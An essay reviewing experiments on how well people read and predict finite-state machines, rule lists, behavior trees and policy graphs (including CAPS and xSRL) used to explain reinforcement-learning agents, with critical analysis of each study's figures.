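Suppose the current output is x and the inputs are a, a, b, a. I2 then produces y, y, x, y, and S2 produces y, x, x, y. A person can predict I2's output from the latest input alone, but needs the previous output as well to predict S2's, because in S2 the input a switches the output between x and y.

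Kendall and Oprea measure this difference in two ways, both adapted from economic theories of limited attention. Partition complexity is the smallest number of patterns needed for every possible history to match exactly one. A pattern links particular past inputs or outputs to the next output. I2 needs two patterns, "a gives y" and "b gives x". S2 needs four, one for each combination of input and previous output. Sparsity complexity is the smallest number of past inputs and outputs a person has to look at to predict the next output. It is one for I2 and two for S2. People solved I2 almost three times as often as S2.

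For S3, no fixed number of recent items is enough to tell where the machine is in its cycle. The cycle runs y, x, x, and the output can stay at x for as long as the second input letter keeps appearing. Someone who has seen only a long run of x's can't tell whether the machine is at the first x or the second, so they would have to look back past the whole run.

Out of 14 measures of complexity, the number of transitions and the number of states best predicted which puzzles people solved, with correlations of about two-thirds or more. The number of transitions did somewhat better, and measures of how irregular the strings of letters looked did badly. Still, these two are far from exact. H2 and I3 score the same on both, but people solved H2 more often. They also solved H3 more often than S2, even though H3 requires more patterns and more items. The ranking also rests on only eight machines.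 Since all of them have two or three states, the experiment can't show how a machine with three states compares with one that has hundreds.

Many people could predict a machine's behavior without being able to describe the machine. Overall, they gave correct descriptions only 65% as often as they made correct predictions, and only 28% as often for H3.

Kendall and Oprea gave another 101 people examples that fitted several machines. When a person's predictions clearly followed one of these machines, it was the simplest one, measured by patterns or items, more than two-thirds of the time. Random choice would have picked the simplest one less than a third of the time. People who learn about a system by watching it may therefore settle on a simple rule that fits what they have seen, even if the system follows a more complicated one.

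The experiment's main limit as evidence about explaining networks is that people had to infer the machine from data, without seeing a diagram. The robot in the first section shows how much this matters. It has the same arrows as I3, except that two of I3's three states share an output. Only 22% of people worked out I3 from twelve examples, but almost anyone could look up the robot's next action in its table. A diagram shows the states and transitions directly, so the reader doesn't have to discover which past events matter.

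I2 might still be somewhat easier to read than S2 when both are drawn as diagrams. To find the output after a hundred inputs, a reader would only need the last input for I2 but would have to count the a's for S2. This suggests that the difficulty of reading a machine depends on how much of the past affects its next step, but Kendall and Oprea's experiment did not test this.

### Following a rule that someone else provides

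Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, used a task closer to reading. People received a rule in words and only had to carry it out. One simple rule was to choose x until an a appears, then switch to y. Random letters appeared on the screen, and the person typed the response the rule required. After people had followed several rules, Oprea measured how burdensome they found each one by how much they would pay to avoid following it again.

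The number of states clearly mattered in this task. Two of the rules correspond to strategies for a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The two-state rule is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. The four-state rule is to cooperate until the other player has defected three times, then defect, and start again once the other player cooperates. People would pay twice as much to avoid the four-state rule as to avoid the two-state rule, and they took three times as long to follow it.

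These two rules differ in more than their number of states, so Oprea also varied the features separately. Adding a state increased difficulty about twice as much as adding a transition. Ending in a state that a person never has to leave reduced difficulty about as much as removing a state. Two machines of the same size could therefore differ in difficulty, as with Kendall and Oprea's puzzles.

Oprea's results give a reason to minimize state machines. Some of the rules contained redundant states that could be merged without changing any response. People found these rules no less burdensome than similar rules in which every state was necessary. They apparently followed the rules as worded and did not simplify them in their heads. If people read diagrams the same way, software that merges redundant states would help by making a simplification they wouldn't make themselves. But the objection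 from the Atari machines still applies, because a merged state may be harder to interpret even if the machine is easier to follow.

Danesh and colleagues draw a long run of uneventful states as a single arrow, and another result supports this choice. The four-state rule above mostly requires counting to three, which a person can do without thinking of each count as a separate state. People found it much less burdensome than rules without such a shortcut. A run of states in which only time passes is also a count, so the arrow probably leaves out states that a person wouldn't need to think about separately.

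Practice made rules faster and less unpleasant to follow, but most of this benefit disappeared even after superficial changes to the rule. People also found working through a rule mentally more demanding than carrying it out step by step. Forward prediction from a diagram requires this kind of mental work, so it may be more tiring than the diagram's size suggests.

Oprea found that the number of states affects difficulty, while Kendall and Oprea found that it predicts little, probably because the two tasks make different demands. Someone following a rule has to remember which state they are in, and more states mean more to keep track of. Someone inferring a machine has to work out which past events matter, which can be difficult even with only two states. Reading a diagram reduces both problems, because the diagram shows what matters and the reader can keep a finger on the current state instead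 of remembering it.

*Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023) offers some evidence that keeping track of states is the hard part of following a procedure. People in the experiment chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. The best procedure was moderately complex, but most people used one with fewer states, which was often worse. When a computer tracked and organized past events for them, people switched to the complex procedure. A diagram that highlights the machine's current state might help readers in a similar way, although the experiment studied which procedures people choose, not how well they read them.

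Oprea also found only a very weak relationship between the features that made rules burdensome and the features that caused mistakes. A person might dislike a ten-state diagram and read it slowly, but still read it correctly.

### Learning a machine by operating it

Buchner and Funke tested a larger range of sizes in *Finite-state Automata* (1993). They asked 68 students to explore two imaginary devices by pressing buttons on a screen and watching the display. The smaller device had 9 states and worked like a primitive ticket machine, and the larger had 46 states and worked like a cash machine. The labels on the buttons and displays meant almost nothing, so the students couldn't rely on what they knew about real machines.

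Buchner and Funke compared the complexity of the devices using a formula that software engineers apply to programs. For a connected diagram with e transitions and n states, the complexity is e − n + 2. The small device has 39 transitions and 9 states, so its complexity is 39 − 9 + 2 = 32. The large one has 304 transitions and 46 states, so its complexity is 304 − 46 + 2 = 260.

Each student explored a device for two rounds of 50 steps. After each round, the students answered forward prediction questions, in which they predicted the next state from a given state and button setting. They did clearly worse on the large device. They then tried to reach a certain state as often as possible in 50 steps. The best group reached it an average of 2.6 times out of a possible 12 on the small device and 0.9 times out of a possible 5 on the large one, so both devices were very hard to control even after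 100 steps of exploration.

Two-thirds of the students had a memory aid, a window that showed the last six steps and let them look back at earlier ones. On the small device, these students tried more of the possible transitions and predicted the next state better than those without it. On the large device, the aid made no significant difference, perhaps because six steps are a tiny part of a machine with 304 transitions.

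Structure also affected difficulty in this experiment. On both devices, one button acted as an off switch, returning the machine to its starting state regardless of the other buttons. Another button changed what the remaining buttons did. The students understood the off switch much better. This fits Kendall and Oprea's measures, since students can predict the off switch's effect from a single item but have to combine the other button with something else to understand it.

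The experiment can't separate the effect of states from the effect of transitions, because the large device had about five times as many states and eight times as many transitions. The students answered questions about a state machine, but they learned about it by operating it and never saw it drawn.

### Rules that stay on the page

Two related experiments tested people with the explanation in front of them, as readers usually have it. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of independent if-then rules. Decision sets have no states, but experimenters can easily vary their length and their defined terms separately.

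Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and told them that a computer had learned the preferences of some aliens. Each question showed facts about an alien, a list of rules and a recommendation, and the person had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In one example, the alien is coughing and it is the weekend. One rule defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and another recommends fruit and grains for a windy weekend. Half of the people checked meals and the rest checked medicines. Using aliens kept people from relying on their own knowledge of food or medicine.

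*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated this with 900 new recruits and added two tasks. In one, forward prediction, people chose a recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer.

Both teams varied the number of lines, the length of each line's conclusion, the number of new concepts such as "windy", and how often the same condition appeared. They also compared naming a concept with writing out its definition wherever it was needed. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, among people who answered correctly:

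| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, meals | Narayanan and colleagues, medicines | Lage and colleagues, meals | Lage and colleagues, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Writing definitions out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
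| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

New concepts slowed people the most, in both experiments and with both kinds of recommendation. Additional lines had a smaller effect, which in the second experiment was statistically reliable for only one kind of recommendation. Repeating conditions had little effect. So two explanations of the same length can take very different amounts of time to read if one requires the reader to apply more definitions.

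People were about 8 to 15 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written out in place than when the concept was named and defined separately. Both teams had expected names to help, because they break a long rule into shorter ones. But with a name, the reader has to look in two places, and the list is a line longer. Lage and colleagues suggest that this made the rules harder to scan and that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the disadvantage.

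This could be a problem for state machines, because every state is a kind of defined concept. To understand the label "B", a reader has to find the arrows into and out of it. But people in these experiments had to use every new concept to get the answer, whereas a reader tracing a short sequence needs only the states along the way. For forward prediction, the number of states a sequence passes through may therefore matter more than the total number in the diagram. To check that a machine never does something, though, a reader might have to consider every state.

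Accuracy changed much less than speed. In the first experiment, the clearest effects were with medicines, where people made more mistakes as the list got longer but fewer as the number of new concepts rose. Narayanan and colleagues speculate that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and concentrate. In the second experiment, none of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, but the type of question did. People were less accurate at judging the effect of a changed fact than at making a recommendation.

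Size may still be a problem. Both teams told people to put accuracy ahead of speed, so they could take longer over a harder explanation, which an operator who has to react within seconds couldn't do. The teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 recruits in the second experiment. The longest list had ten lines, apart from definitions. These results aren't evidence that people would read a machine with hundreds of states slowly but correctly.

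Research on decision trees also gives reasons not to judge readability by size alone. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) object that algorithms usually ignore comprehensibility or reduce it to model complexity. They warn that this can produce trees too simple to be accurate or comprehensible, so they set out to test several tree properties that might affect readers. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

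A model's layout can also affect how hard it is to read. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule...* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared several formats in a credit-scoring task. According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people preferred decision tables and answered more accurately with them. Comparing a tree with a table by counting nodes and rows would miss this effect of layout.

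### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* that an explanation that is too complex can leave people less accurate than if they had no explanation. They define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied examples with the explanation, minus the accuracy of people who studied only the examples. They call the explanation beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

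They propose that a learned rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first concerns learning the rule. Ai and colleagues model a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be written with the available building blocks. If a rule has n clauses, each with at most j conditions, and there are m templates for clauses and p building blocks, the number of possible rules is

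mⁿ × pⁿ⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾.

In the experiment by Ai and colleagues, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each clause could take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. That gives about a thousand possible rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. The researchers predict that an explanation will do harm if this number exceeds what a group of people can handle.

The second limit concerns the mental effort of applying the rule, which they estimate by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. Finding one legal move on a given board takes 34, including the board before and after the move. They predict that an explanation won't help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game.

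They tested this with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. For example, to win in two moves, the player should make a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none. The rule for winning in three moves builds on this one and has seven clauses when written out in full.

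The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, none of whom had done especially well or badly on a first test. All of them studied nine examples of right and wrong moves. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the program's rules. Everyone then took a second test without explanations, and the results depended on the rule:

- On positions winnable in one move, the explanations made no clear difference. The rule was no cheaper to apply than simply looking for the winning move.
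- On positions winnable in two moves, people who had seen the explanations did better than those who hadn't.
- On positions winnable in three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations than they had done before.

Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the three-move rule, and following a half-remembered rule can be worse than using one's own judgment. The difficulty of the positions can't fully explain the harm, because the two groups were equally good at them at the start.

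The result is important but rests on little evidence. The harm came from one rule in one game. Ai and colleagues also estimated the first limit from strategy descriptions that participants wrote in the same experiments, putting it at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students. A proper test of the window would set the limits in advance and try them on new people. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effects, possibly because many people already knew the game. The student group was too small to draw conclusions from, with nine people in the main comparison.

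The participants also had to remember what they had read. An engineer can look back at a state diagram, and so might be able to use a seven-clause rule that would be useless from memory. The cognitive window is therefore most relevant to people who study an explanation and then have to act without it, such as drivers trained on how an automated car behaves.

### Pruning to fit working memory

Some researchers try to avoid such overload by setting a maximum size in advance. Ai and colleagues mention a 1995 program that learned chess endgames and used at most seven clauses, give or take two, to define each concept. This limit comes from the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory.

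Miller's estimate of how many items people can hold in memory is hard to apply to diagrams for two reasons. First, the items are chunks, and their size depends on what a person knows. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items to someone who doesn't recognize them and three to someone who sees the names of American agencies. Similarly, an expert might see ten states as one familiar maneuver. Second, a printed diagram stays in view, so readers don't have to hold all of it in memory.

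Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Model Alignment*, apply a similar idea to behavior trees. A behavior tree divides a task into smaller tasks. Some of its nodes carry out steps in order, and others try a main plan and switch to a backup if it fails. The researchers build these trees from recordings of trained networks playing six Atari games, the same six that Koul and colleagues first used. They then use "cognitive pruning" to remove branches and keep the tree within the limits of working memory, which they put at about four levels.

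To test the result, they asked ten people multiple-choice questions about the explanations and had them fill in a standard questionnaire about mental effort:

| Method | Correct answers | Mental effort (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned behavior tree | 85% | 40 |
| Earlier type of behavior tree | 75% | 45 |
| Decision tree | 70% | 50 |
| Method based on a neural network | 65% | 60 |

The pruned trees got the best scores, but this doesn't show that pruning was responsible. The methods also build their models differently, and the comparison doesn't include an unpruned version of the same tree. The improvement could come from how Wan and colleagues divide a game into subtasks. With ten participants, a 5-point difference in effort could also easily be chance, and Wan and colleagues report only averages.

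The pruning procedure is also less closely tied to memory than its name suggests. It removes branches layer by layer and stops when the tree's score for imitating the network falls below a set fraction, λ, of the full tree's score (90% if λ is 0.9). This rule preserves the match with the network but doesn't limit the tree to a size a person can remember. If the network's behavior is complicated, the tree could still be large when pruning stops.

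Pruning may also remove what a reader most needs to see. Wan and colleagues trim branches that lead to low rewards, which are the situations where the agent does badly. Someone who wanted to know how the agent fails could read the pruned tree easily and never find out. A fair test would give some people the full tree and others the pruned one, then ask both groups about the agent's usual behavior and the behavior that pruning removed.

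## What names for states contribute to prediction

To predict an agent's next move from a state diagram, a person has to find the state that matches the current situation and then read off the action. If the states are named with arbitrary numbers, finding the right one is close to impossible, however small the diagram is. Some researchers therefore attach words or pictures to the states. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), short for "comprehensible abstract policy summaries", used English phrases and tested them on people recruited online, alongside two kinds of policy graph that had no such phrases.

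### How CAPS groups situations

CAPS works from a recording of fewer than 500 steps taken by a trained agent. For each step, the recording contains the situation, the action, the next situation, the agent's estimate of future reward (its value), and a measure of how undecided the agent was between actions.

A clustering algorithm called CLTree sorts these steps into groups. It scatters artificial data points evenly over the range of possible values, then grows a decision tree that separates the real points from the artificial ones. Because the real points bunch together, the tree's splits mark off groups of them, and each group becomes a node of the policy graph. Pruning the tree merges neighboring groups, so a user can make the graph coarser or finer by choosing the tree's height.

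For users who don't want to choose, CAPS picks the height with the lowest score:

score = value error + action entropy + α × number of groups

The value error compares the average value of the situations in each group with the value calculated from the graph's arrows. Action entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a group. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and about 1.58 bits if it uses three actions equally often. The parameter α sets the penalty for each extra node. If α were 0.05, a graph with 12 nodes would score better than one with 8 only if the sum of the other two terms were more than 0.2 lower.

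McCalmon and colleagues call the graph with the best score optimal, but the score doesn't include any measure of readers' performance. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would make the value error a hundred times larger, which could make a bigger graph score best, even though the best behavior would stay the same.

CAPS estimates the probabilities on the graph's arrows from the same recording. It also outlines in red the tenth of the nodes where the agent is most certain which action to take. McCalmon and colleagues treat this certainty as a sign that the choice of action matters there.

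### How a group gets its label

The user supplies the predicates that make up the labels. For Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to get out of a valley, there were five predicates for position, such as "on the left slope", and five for velocity, such as "moving right quickly". Supplying predicates takes some programming, since according to the instructions for the public *CAPS* code, anyone with a new task has to write a class that contains them. Most people with no technical background therefore couldn't set up a CAPS graph, though they may be able to read one.

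CAPS then builds each label in three steps:

1. It checks which predicates are true in each recorded situation in the group.
2. It keeps every predicate that is true in more than a set share of those situations, β.
3. It joins the remaining predicates. The user has marked which ones can't be true together, such as "moving left slowly" and "moving right slowly", and CAPS joins these with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated within the group, and otherwise with "or".

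The threshold β replaces a stricter rule. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system with which robots describe their own policies and answer questions from the people who work with them. According to McCalmon and colleagues, their method includes a predicate in a description only if it is true in every situation the description covers. One exception removes it, so descriptions tend to thin out as the data grow. McCalmon and colleagues compared the two methods on three groups from CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The table shortens the wording slightly:

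| Group | CAPS label | Label from Hayes and Shah's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pole standing up; cart moving left or right; cart on the left or in the middle | none |
| 2 | pole stabilizing to the right or standing up; cart moving right; cart in the middle | pole not falling left; cart moving right; cart in the middle |
| 3 | pole stabilizing to the left or standing up; cart moving left; cart in the middle | cart moving left |

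The CAPS label for group 1 is long but excludes little. "Moving left or right" rules out only a cart that is standing still, and "on the left or in the middle" rules out only the right-hand side. The remaining part, "standing up", is true most of the time if the agent balances reasonably well.

The label also doesn't separate group 1 from its neighbors. If the pole is upright and the cart is moving right through the middle of the track, the situation fits groups 1 and 2 equally well. If the cart is moving left instead, it fits groups 1 and 3. So a person could read every label correctly and still not know which state the agent is in.

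The threshold can even allow words that are usually false. Two mutually exclusive predicates can both pass only if β is below one half, so it must have been below one half for these labels. Suppose β is 0.3, and in one group the pole stands up 40% of the time and is in each of three other positions 20% of the time. The label would then be "standing up", which is false 60% of the time.

The correlation rule can also mislead, because correlation measures whether two predicates vary together, not whether both are usually true. If two independent predicates are each true in 90% of situations, both are true in 81%. But their correlation is zero, so the label uses "or" where "and" would usually be correct.

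Hayes and Shah's rule has the opposite weakness, because its labels are true of every recorded situation in the group but may give almost no information. McCalmon and colleagues didn't test these labels on readers, so it is unclear which weakness does more harm.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that start from the predicates instead and put situations in the same node if the same predicates are true of them. This guarantees that every label is correct. But the agent may act differently in two situations that the predicates don't distinguish, and the graph will still put them in one node. CAPS groups situations before naming the groups, so badly chosen predicates harm only the labels.

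### The two rival graphs

Topin and Veloso first group the recorded steps by action. They then split each group on the yes-or-no feature that makes the largest difference to the value, and keep splitting until no feature makes much difference. Each node in the finished graph has an identifying number with an action written beside it.

Topin and Veloso's method produces a kind of label for each group of states, although the graph doesn't show it. Every split uses a specific feature, so each group has an exact rule for what belongs to it. They tested the method on a simulated workshop where an agent makes items out of other items. In one graph, node 16 covers all situations in which items 2 and 3 are present, and the agent's action there is to make item 1. A supervisor who knows that item 1 requires items 2 and 3 could tell that the agent has learned the dependency from this rule, but not from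 the number 16. People can understand such rules only if the features mean something to them. Topin and Veloso wrote in 2019 that they were running a user study of different ways to present their graphs, but they had no results yet.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, attached a picture to each state. They recorded the last hidden layer of networks playing Atari games, which gave them 512 numbers for each of 120,000 game situations. They reduced these numbers to a two-dimensional map and grouped the points on it into clusters, which served as the states. Their clustering algorithm also uses the moments just before and after each situation, so a cluster tends to cover a continuous stretch of play. They used 15 to 25 clusters because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyze and smaller ones too simple. Each cluster's picture is the average of its screens.

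Zahavy and colleagues interpreted the clusters themselves, using hand-made features such as the ball's position and the number of bricks left. In Breakout, they recognized clusters in which the network digs a tunnel through the bricks on the left, and others in which it keeps the ball above the bricks. In the submarine game Seaquest, they concluded that the network sometimes shoots at divers it should rescue because it mistakes them for enemies. These findings are useful, but the experts who made them had more information than averaged images alone.

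An example in their paper also suggests a weakness of pictures. An agent walks through a maze to a ball and then returns. Grouping its situations by position alone mixes the way there with the way back, so the groups don't match what the agent is doing. A picture of the agent in a corridor has the same problem, since it doesn't show which way the agent is heading.

### The Mountain Car experiment

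In Mountain Car, the car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. It can't build up enough momentum by driving straight at the flag. The trained agent rocks the car back and forth until it is high on the left slope, then mostly stops accelerating and lets it roll. McCalmon and colleagues chose this task because the agent's behavior can surprise laypeople.

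They picked three frames from one run, with the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope. Each worker saw one frame with one of the three graphs and was asked which state of the graph represents the current scene, then which action the agent will probably take next. Workers learned the correct answer to the first question before they answered the second. A fourth group had no graph and answered only the question about the action.

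*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the paper, adds details about the workers. All had strong approval records on the recruitment platform. A timer made them spend at least 60 seconds on the first question and 30 on the second, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. The 2022 paper reports 120 participants, but its table lists 163 responses, and the journal version gives the number of workers as 163.

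| Graph | Responses | Right state | Right action | Both right | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

The advantage of CAPS is far too large to be chance, even with groups this small. The abstract gives it as 80% against 10% for the next best graph, but those figures come from only the 20 longest responses in each group, so they represent 16 people against 2. Over all responses, the comparison is 70% against 16%.

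McCalmon and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that, except with Topin and Veloso's graph, people who spent more time did better. With Zahavy and colleagues' graph, the share of people who got both answers right drops from 16% of all responses to 13% of the 30 longest and 10% of the 20 longest. With Topin and Veloso's graph, the share who chose the right action rises from 28% to 40%. Counting only long responses therefore makes CAPS look better and its closest rival look worse.

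### How much of the advantage comes from the names

Without a graph, only one of 33 people chose the right action. Guessing among three actions would have given about 11 correct answers, so something must have misled people, probably the natural idea that the car should accelerate toward the flag. The three frames evidently showed moments when intuition misleads, and a graph would presumably help less when the obvious action is right.

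People reached 28% with Topin and Veloso's graph, about the level of guessing. They got one of 39 state questions right, which shows that people can't match a picture of a car to a numbered state, but not whether the rest of the graph was hard to read. Because "both right" requires the correct state, an unlabeled graph is almost bound to score badly on that measure.

The action question is more revealing, because everyone who had a graph knew the correct state by then. The percentages allow a rough reconstruction of who got it right:

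| Graph | Right action among people who had found the state | Right action among people who had not |
|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 32 of 36 | 8 of 10 |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 7 of 19 | 14 of 26 |

People who had to be told the state chose the right action about as often as people who had found it themselves. Once everyone knew the state, 87% of people using CAPS chose the right action, compared with 47% of people using Zahavy and colleagues' graph. Labels can't have caused this gap by helping people find the state, because everyone already knew it.

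There are other possible causes. The arrows in a CAPS graph show single actions, whereas Zahavy and colleagues designed theirs to show longer maneuvers from one cluster to another. This difference may have put their graph at a disadvantage on this question. The labels may also have made the agent's strategy believable. Someone who can follow the car up the left slope and back down might be more willing to choose an action that looks wrong. That would be a benefit of names, but the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the arrows.

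The state question is a better test of the names. CAPS readers answered it correctly 78% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had pictures. Even this difference may not be due to the words alone, because the graphs also differed in layout and in how they grouped situations. Researchers could isolate the effect of the words by giving some people the original CAPS graph and others the same graph with numbers or average pictures in place of the labels, but McCalmon and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

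The frames also made the labels harder to use, because half of the Mountain Car predicates describe velocity, which a still frame doesn't show. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that words like "slowly" and "quickly" are subjective. They plan to use short video clips instead of stills, which might raise the 78%.

### Graph size and the 2023 additions

McCalmon and colleagues also tested CAPS graphs of different sizes. They report that the graph selected by their score gave the best balance between people's accuracy and how clearly each node pointed to a single action. This mildly supports the score but doesn't establish that the selected graph was the easiest to read, because it was judged on both goals at once. They also found that when people identified the state correctly, they chose the correct action about 90% of the time or more. Within this range of sizes, extra nodes therefore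 seem to matter mainly because they make the right node harder to find.

Liu and colleagues labeled each node with how many steps the agent still needs to finish and how likely it is to fail. They then sent a link to 50 students at their university. In the Mountain Car part, 44 students used the graph to answer questions about the agent. They were right 79.5% of the time about how many steps it would take, and 97.7% of the time about both how likely it was to fail from the start and what it would do in a certain state.

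The high score on the action question fits the earlier result, since these students also knew the state and only had to read off the action. The study therefore doesn't show whether they could have found the state themselves.

The students could then ask up to three "what if" questions, such as what would happen if the agent took a different action, and they rated their confidence before and after. The abstract reports that 68.2% of users became more confident, but in the paper's table for Mountain Car, 21 of the 44 students (47.7%) became more confident, 8 became less confident and 15 stayed the same. In a simpler grid task, 29.4% became more confident and 19.6% became less confident. The study had no comparison group, so the increases could come from the new numbers, the graph itself or just spending more time on the task.

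### Names written by language models

A language model can write the descriptions, so a user doesn't have to supply a list of predicates. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to imitate the agent. For a given situation, they convert the tree path that leads to the agent's action into text and ask a language model to explain the action from that text. The result explains one decision rather than labeling a whole state, but it raises the same question of whether the words fit the behavior.

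They illustrate this with a search-and-rescue task in which an engineer is heading east. One version of the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, and another explores all the rooms first. Both might make the same move in the same place, so a reader can't tell them apart from a description of the scene, but can from the path through the tree, because the exploring engineer's path mostly checks for unexplored rooms and the other's checks for rubble.

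An expert scored GPT-4's explanations of 20 ambiguous situations for agents that explore first. When given the path, GPT-4 named the right strategy 90% of the time. It never did when given only examples of the agent's behavior or no information about the behavior. Even with the path, it identified the agent's specific goal only 35% of the time.

People who read the explanations based on paths predicted the agent's actions more accurately, and they found these explanations as helpful as a human expert's. But Zhang and colleagues also observed that laypeople tend to struggle to recognize invented facts. This suggests that a wrong label on a state diagram may be more dangerous than a vague one. If two CartPole labels fit the same scene, a reader has a reason to doubt them, but has no such reason to doubt a label that is specific and fluent but wrong. This remains a guess, because there appears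 to be no experiment that gives people the same state diagram with accurate, vague and wrong labels.

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) went further and had a language model summarize an agent's whole policy in text. In a large user study, 75.5% of participants preferred these summaries to explanations based on demonstrations of the agent's behavior. This shows that people like to read about a policy in words, but it is weak evidence that the summaries are accurate, because laypeople find it hard to notice when a language model has made something up.

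## State diagrams tested on questions of safety and teamwork

People in the Mountain Car experiment had to find the agent's current state and name its next action. Someone responsible for a robot usually has harder questions, such as why it turned away, whether it will arrive safely and whether it will get in another robot's way. A few research groups have given people a policy graph and asked them questions like these.

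### Adding risk and reward to the graph

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS, the policy graph with English labels, which some of the same researchers helped build. The agent in the study has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, but a CAPS graph doesn't show how dangerous each group of situations is.

To add this, they train one estimator of future reward and another of future risk. For a situation s and an action a, the risk estimate is

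Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

Here c₀ is the cost of breaking a safety rule now, c₁ is the cost one step later, and so on. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, so later costs count for less. If γ is 0.9 and a collision has a cost of 1, the estimate for an agent that is certain to collide in two steps is 0.81.

Each node of the xSRL graph shows the average risk and reward of the situations it covers, so a dangerous situation can go unnoticed among safe ones. For example, if nine situations have a risk of 0.05 and a tenth has 0.95, the node shows 0.14.

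If an agent has separate policies for safety and for its task, the graph can also show which one drove an action. The safety policy takes over when the task policy's choice looks too risky. An arrow gets the label "safety decision" if the safety policy made most of the decisions in that node, and "task decision" otherwise.

### The user studies

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, some of them second-year students at their institution and the rest from an online platform. They compared three kinds of explanation: the risk and reward values at particular moments, the plain CAPS graph, and the xSRL graph, which combines the two. They also used three methods for making the agent safer, which they call patches. AdvExRL and RRL-MF add a separate safety policy, while SQRL trains one policy for both the task and safety. Pairing each explanation with each patch gave nine conditions, with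 30 people in each.

Everyone watched three videos. The agent succeeded in the first, failed in the second when an attacker forced harmful actions on it, and succeeded in the third under attack with a patch. People then answered the same questions about an attacked agent without a patch and one with a patch:

- What will the agent probably do in a high-risk state?
- Why did it choose that action (to reach the goal, to avoid risk or in response to the attack)?
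- Will it reach the goal safely?

The table shows the average accuracy over all three questions:

| Explanation | No patch | Any patch | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 48.1% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Plain graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 80.0% | 40.2% (probably 67.8%) | 73.3% |
| xSRL graph | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

The 40.2% figure is almost certainly a misprint. Thirty people answered three questions each, for a total of 90 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 equals 40.2%. A score of 61 out of 90, or 67.8%, would produce the 73.7% average that the paper reports for the plain graph.

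Both graphs did better than the values alone, most clearly for the agent without a patch. But adding the values to the graph made little difference. The two graphs had the same accuracy for the agent without a patch. For the agent with a patch, the xSRL graph led by 3.7 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 270, which could easily be chance.

If the misprint is corrected in this way, the whole lead comes from RRL-MF. People with the xSRL graph gave ten more correct answers about that agent, one more about AdvExRL and one fewer about SQRL. SQRL has no separate safety policy, so its arrows have no decision labels and the xSRL graph adds only the numbers, which don't seem to have helped on their own. The labels may have helped with RRL-MF, where they showed the responsible policy correctly 94.7% of the time, compared with 59.2% for AdvExRL. This is only a possibility, because each condition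 had just 30 people.

Shefin and colleagues suggest that the patched agents were easier to understand because people could see the risk rise and then fall. That can't be the full explanation, because people who saw the plain graph, which had no risk values, also did better on patched agents.

### Did the plain graph fail to explain why?

Shefin and colleagues write, citing their user studies, that CAPS alone did not give users enough insight into why the agent chose an action. This is plausible, because the arrows in a plain graph don't show why the agent chose each action, so readers have to infer the reason from the labels of the surrounding nodes.

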